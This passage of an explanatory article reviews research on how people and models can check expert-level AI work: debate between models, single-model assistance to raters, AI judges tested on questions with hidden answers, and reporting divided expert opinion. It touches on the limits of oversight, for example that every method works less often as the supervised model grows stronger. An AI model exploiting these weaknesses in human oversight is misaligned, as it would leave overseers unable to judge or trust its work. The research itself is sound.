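The formal part may also be incomplete. On the same day, T. Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a proof about the unforced Navier–Stokes equations with about 600,000 lines of Lean. When Liu wrote, they had not yet released the numerical part of the proof, so outsiders could not check the whole argument.

Lean also can't show that a result is new or properly credited. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, came with a formal proof for all ten results. But experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. And most expert work has no theorem to check, because claims like "this diet is good for your heart" can't be written in Lean.

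### Debates between models

In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a less knowledgeable person decides which is right. The hope is that people can recognise a flaw when the opposing model points it out, even if they would not have found it themselves.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 507 people and ten little-known scientific and technical topics. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half started with a false belief about the topic, by design. Another group questioned a single AI adviser instructed to argue for one of the statements. Language models also judged some of the debates.

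| Who decided | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, after questioning one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, voting after a debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B, after a debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

In the groups, votes from more confident voters counted for more. In a separate condition, people who discussed the debate with each other did not become more accurate, going from 63.0% correct to 62.2%.

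Debate clearly corrected some false beliefs, but it didn't make people reliable graders. The percentages in the first row correspond to 92 people, so the final 57.6% has a margin of error of about ten points either way. The participants may have ended up no better than guessing, which would give 50%. The nine-point gap between the final scores of the debate and adviser groups could also be due to chance.

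Among the language models, GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant, but Claude's loss was not. A developer who wants to replace people with a cheaper model can't assume that debate will help that model. Stronger debaters may also make the task harder. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study of four oversight games in which debate worked best, but every method worked less often as the supervised model grew stronger.

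### Help from a single model

A model can also assist experts without an opponent. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 416 people to 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. In one set-up, Claude Sonnet offered up to three possible answers with reasons. In the other, Gemini split the question into parts and answered the ones it was confident about. The table shows how often the majority answer from three people was right.

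| Questions | No help | Help from Sonnet | Help from Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Those Sonnet got wrong alone | 36.7% | 20.6% | |
| Those Gemini got wrong alone | 36.2% | | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people caught far fewer of Sonnet's mistakes when they had its help. They were right where Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all questions without help, and on about 7% with it. When Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, people who picked a suggestion chose the right one only 11% of the time on one set of questions and 16% on another. The researchers did not treat these comparisons as proof of cause, so differences between the groups of raters may explain part of the change.

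The tester could instead collect people's unaided answers and combine them with the model's afterwards. Someone who always knew whether to trust the people or Sonnet would be right 78.0% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. But Shi and colleagues found no rule for combining the answers that came close to 78.0%. Across 260 combinations of settings, even the best rule for each did 0.3 points worse on average than the better of the people alone or the model alone.

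*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) also found no overall benefit from two simple kinds of help, online research and arguments for both possible answers. Participants knew that the model, a version of GPT-4, was right most of the time. In one study, they grew more confident in its answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. In the other, reading the arguments did improve accuracy on questions the model got wrong.

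*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) reports a more positive result. People had to choose which law a piece of online content broke, and some got "evaluative" assistance, which weighs the evidence for and against different options, while others got conventional explanations. When the AI was wrong, the odds of choosing correctly were 11 times as high with evaluative assistance. If 20% of people would have been right with conventional explanations, about 73% would have been right with evaluative assistance. The study did not compare either group with people working alone, so evaluative assistance may only have avoided harm that conventional explanations caused.

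Together with the debate results, this suggests that people need to see arguments against an answer as well as for it. A list of alternatives doesn't seem to be enough, since people still missed the correct suggestions even though Sonnet gave reasons for them.

The same concern applies to critiques written by a model. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos, and some of the assessments contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. They revised their own ratings only about a fifth of the time, whether the AI was right or wrong.

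*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a very small test in which four people read the same AI critique of a research paper and then rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given the paper 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are too few to prove that the critique made people's ratings more alike. But if it did, a tester who measured only agreement would count the loss of independent opinions as an improvement.

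### Questions with hidden answers

A tester can give a judge questions whose answers are known but hidden from it, then count its mistakes. If the judge makes few mistakes, the tester may hope to trust it on questions nobody has answered.

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UQ*, did this with 500 answers that language models gave to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test written by experts. Their most precise method had two models check each answer for errors in several ways and accept it only if it passed every stage. The published percentages imply these counts:

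| | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 16 | 24 |
| Rejected | 49 | 411 |

The method was right 85.4% of the time, slightly less than the 87% it would have scored by rejecting every answer. It is still a useful filter, because 40% of the answers it accepted were correct, compared with 13% of the full set. However, an expert who read only the accepted answers would miss three quarters of the correct ones.

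Nie and colleagues then moved to 500 questions that had gone unanswered for at least two years on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They used a version with one model, o3, as the judge. Answers to 144 questions passed. People managed to check 91 of them, and ten (11%) were correct. On the exam questions, 31% of the answers this version accepted had been correct.

The judge may have been no worse at grading the unsolved questions than the exam. On the exam, it accepted about 34% of correct answers and 11% of wrong ones. If only 4% of the answers to the unsolved questions were correct, the same error rates would explain why people found only 11% of the accepted answers to be correct. Correct answers were probably rarer on these questions, but nobody knows how rare, so the judge's error rates on them are also unknown. A test with hidden answers can't measure those rates.

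The researchers tested for this problem on 30 Stack Exchange questions that had accepted answers, and the judges' accuracy was similar to that on the exam. But questions that have been answered may differ from those nobody has solved. Many of the wrong answers that passed cited references that don't exist, which the judge didn't detect. On the exam, four different models ranked first depending on the judge, and only the strongest judge's ranking matched the true order. Without the answers, a tester couldn't tell which ranking was correct.

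In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) score a proposed solution to a hard mathematics problem by showing it to a model, then having the model solve related problems whose answers they can check. The score is the share of related problems the model gets right, because a correct solution should contain a method that helps solve them.

Each of 70 research-level problems had nine solutions written by language models, four of them correct. When GPT-OSS-120B rated the solutions directly, it ranked a correct one first 67.2% of the time. Scoring each solution by how much it helped the same model solve related problems raised this to 76.3%. The gain depends on having suitable related problems. The mathematicians who had solved the original problems wrote the related ones, for about $600 per package. For a problem nobody has solved, it is harder to know which other problems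 a correct solution should help with.

Hidden answers also don't remove the need for experts to check proofs. In February 2026, mathematicians released ten problems from their own research for a challenge called First Proof. They already had solutions, but a valid proof can use a different approach, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Experts eventually judged about five of OpenAI's ten attempts correct, according to Liu.

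### Reporting how opinion is divided

Some disagreements between experts have no correct answer to uncover. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), experts rated AI replies about mental health. On whether the replies kept proper boundaries, one expert gave 92% of them a 2, while another gave a mix of 3s, 4s and 5s. The two had different views of what an AI must disclaim. An adjudicated label would have recorded whose view prevailed, so the paper warns that adjudication can create a false consensus.

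The alternative is to collect each expert's verdict independently and publish all of them. This also prevents a misleading comparison that *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes, in which an expert scores no better than someone labelling at random. If physicians split evenly and the tester uses one physician's verdict as the correct answer, another physician will match it half the time, as often as a coin flip would.

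A user can compare the gap between two systems' scores with the gap between experts' ratings of the same work. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), agents with added instructions scored 0.39 points higher than ordinary ones, but the two experts' ratings differed by 0.67 points on average. A small gap can still be real if it holds over enough examples, but these experts showed no measurable agreement about which work was better, so the 0.39-point gap is a poor reason to choose one system over the other. *How to Evaluate Medical AI* (2025) similarly scores a model by its agreement with experts relative to the experts' agreement with one another.

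A user can also calculate each model's score separately from each expert's verdicts. In this invented example, three physicians have graded the same answers from two models:

| | Physician 1 | Physician 2 | Physician 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 72 | 70 | 44 | 62 |
| Model B | 62 | 60 | 58 | 60 |

A hospital that saw only the averages would choose model A, but the full table gives it a reason to ask the third physician what went wrong. If model A overlooked a dangerous drug interaction, the hospital can verify this and perhaps reject the model. If the physician objected because model A recommended comfort care instead of leaving the choice to the family, the hospital has to decide which approach it wants.

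For the son of the woman with pneumonia, learning that six of ten physicians would choose comfort care is more useful than a single recommendation, because it shows him that informed people disagree. But ten physicians are too few to estimate medical opinion precisely. If they were chosen at random, a six-to-four split is compatible with about 26% to 88% of all physicians favouring comfort care. Most benchmarks, including HealthBench, have far fewer than ten experts per answer. Even a precise figure would only describe what physicians would choose, but the decision should depend on what his mother would have wanted.
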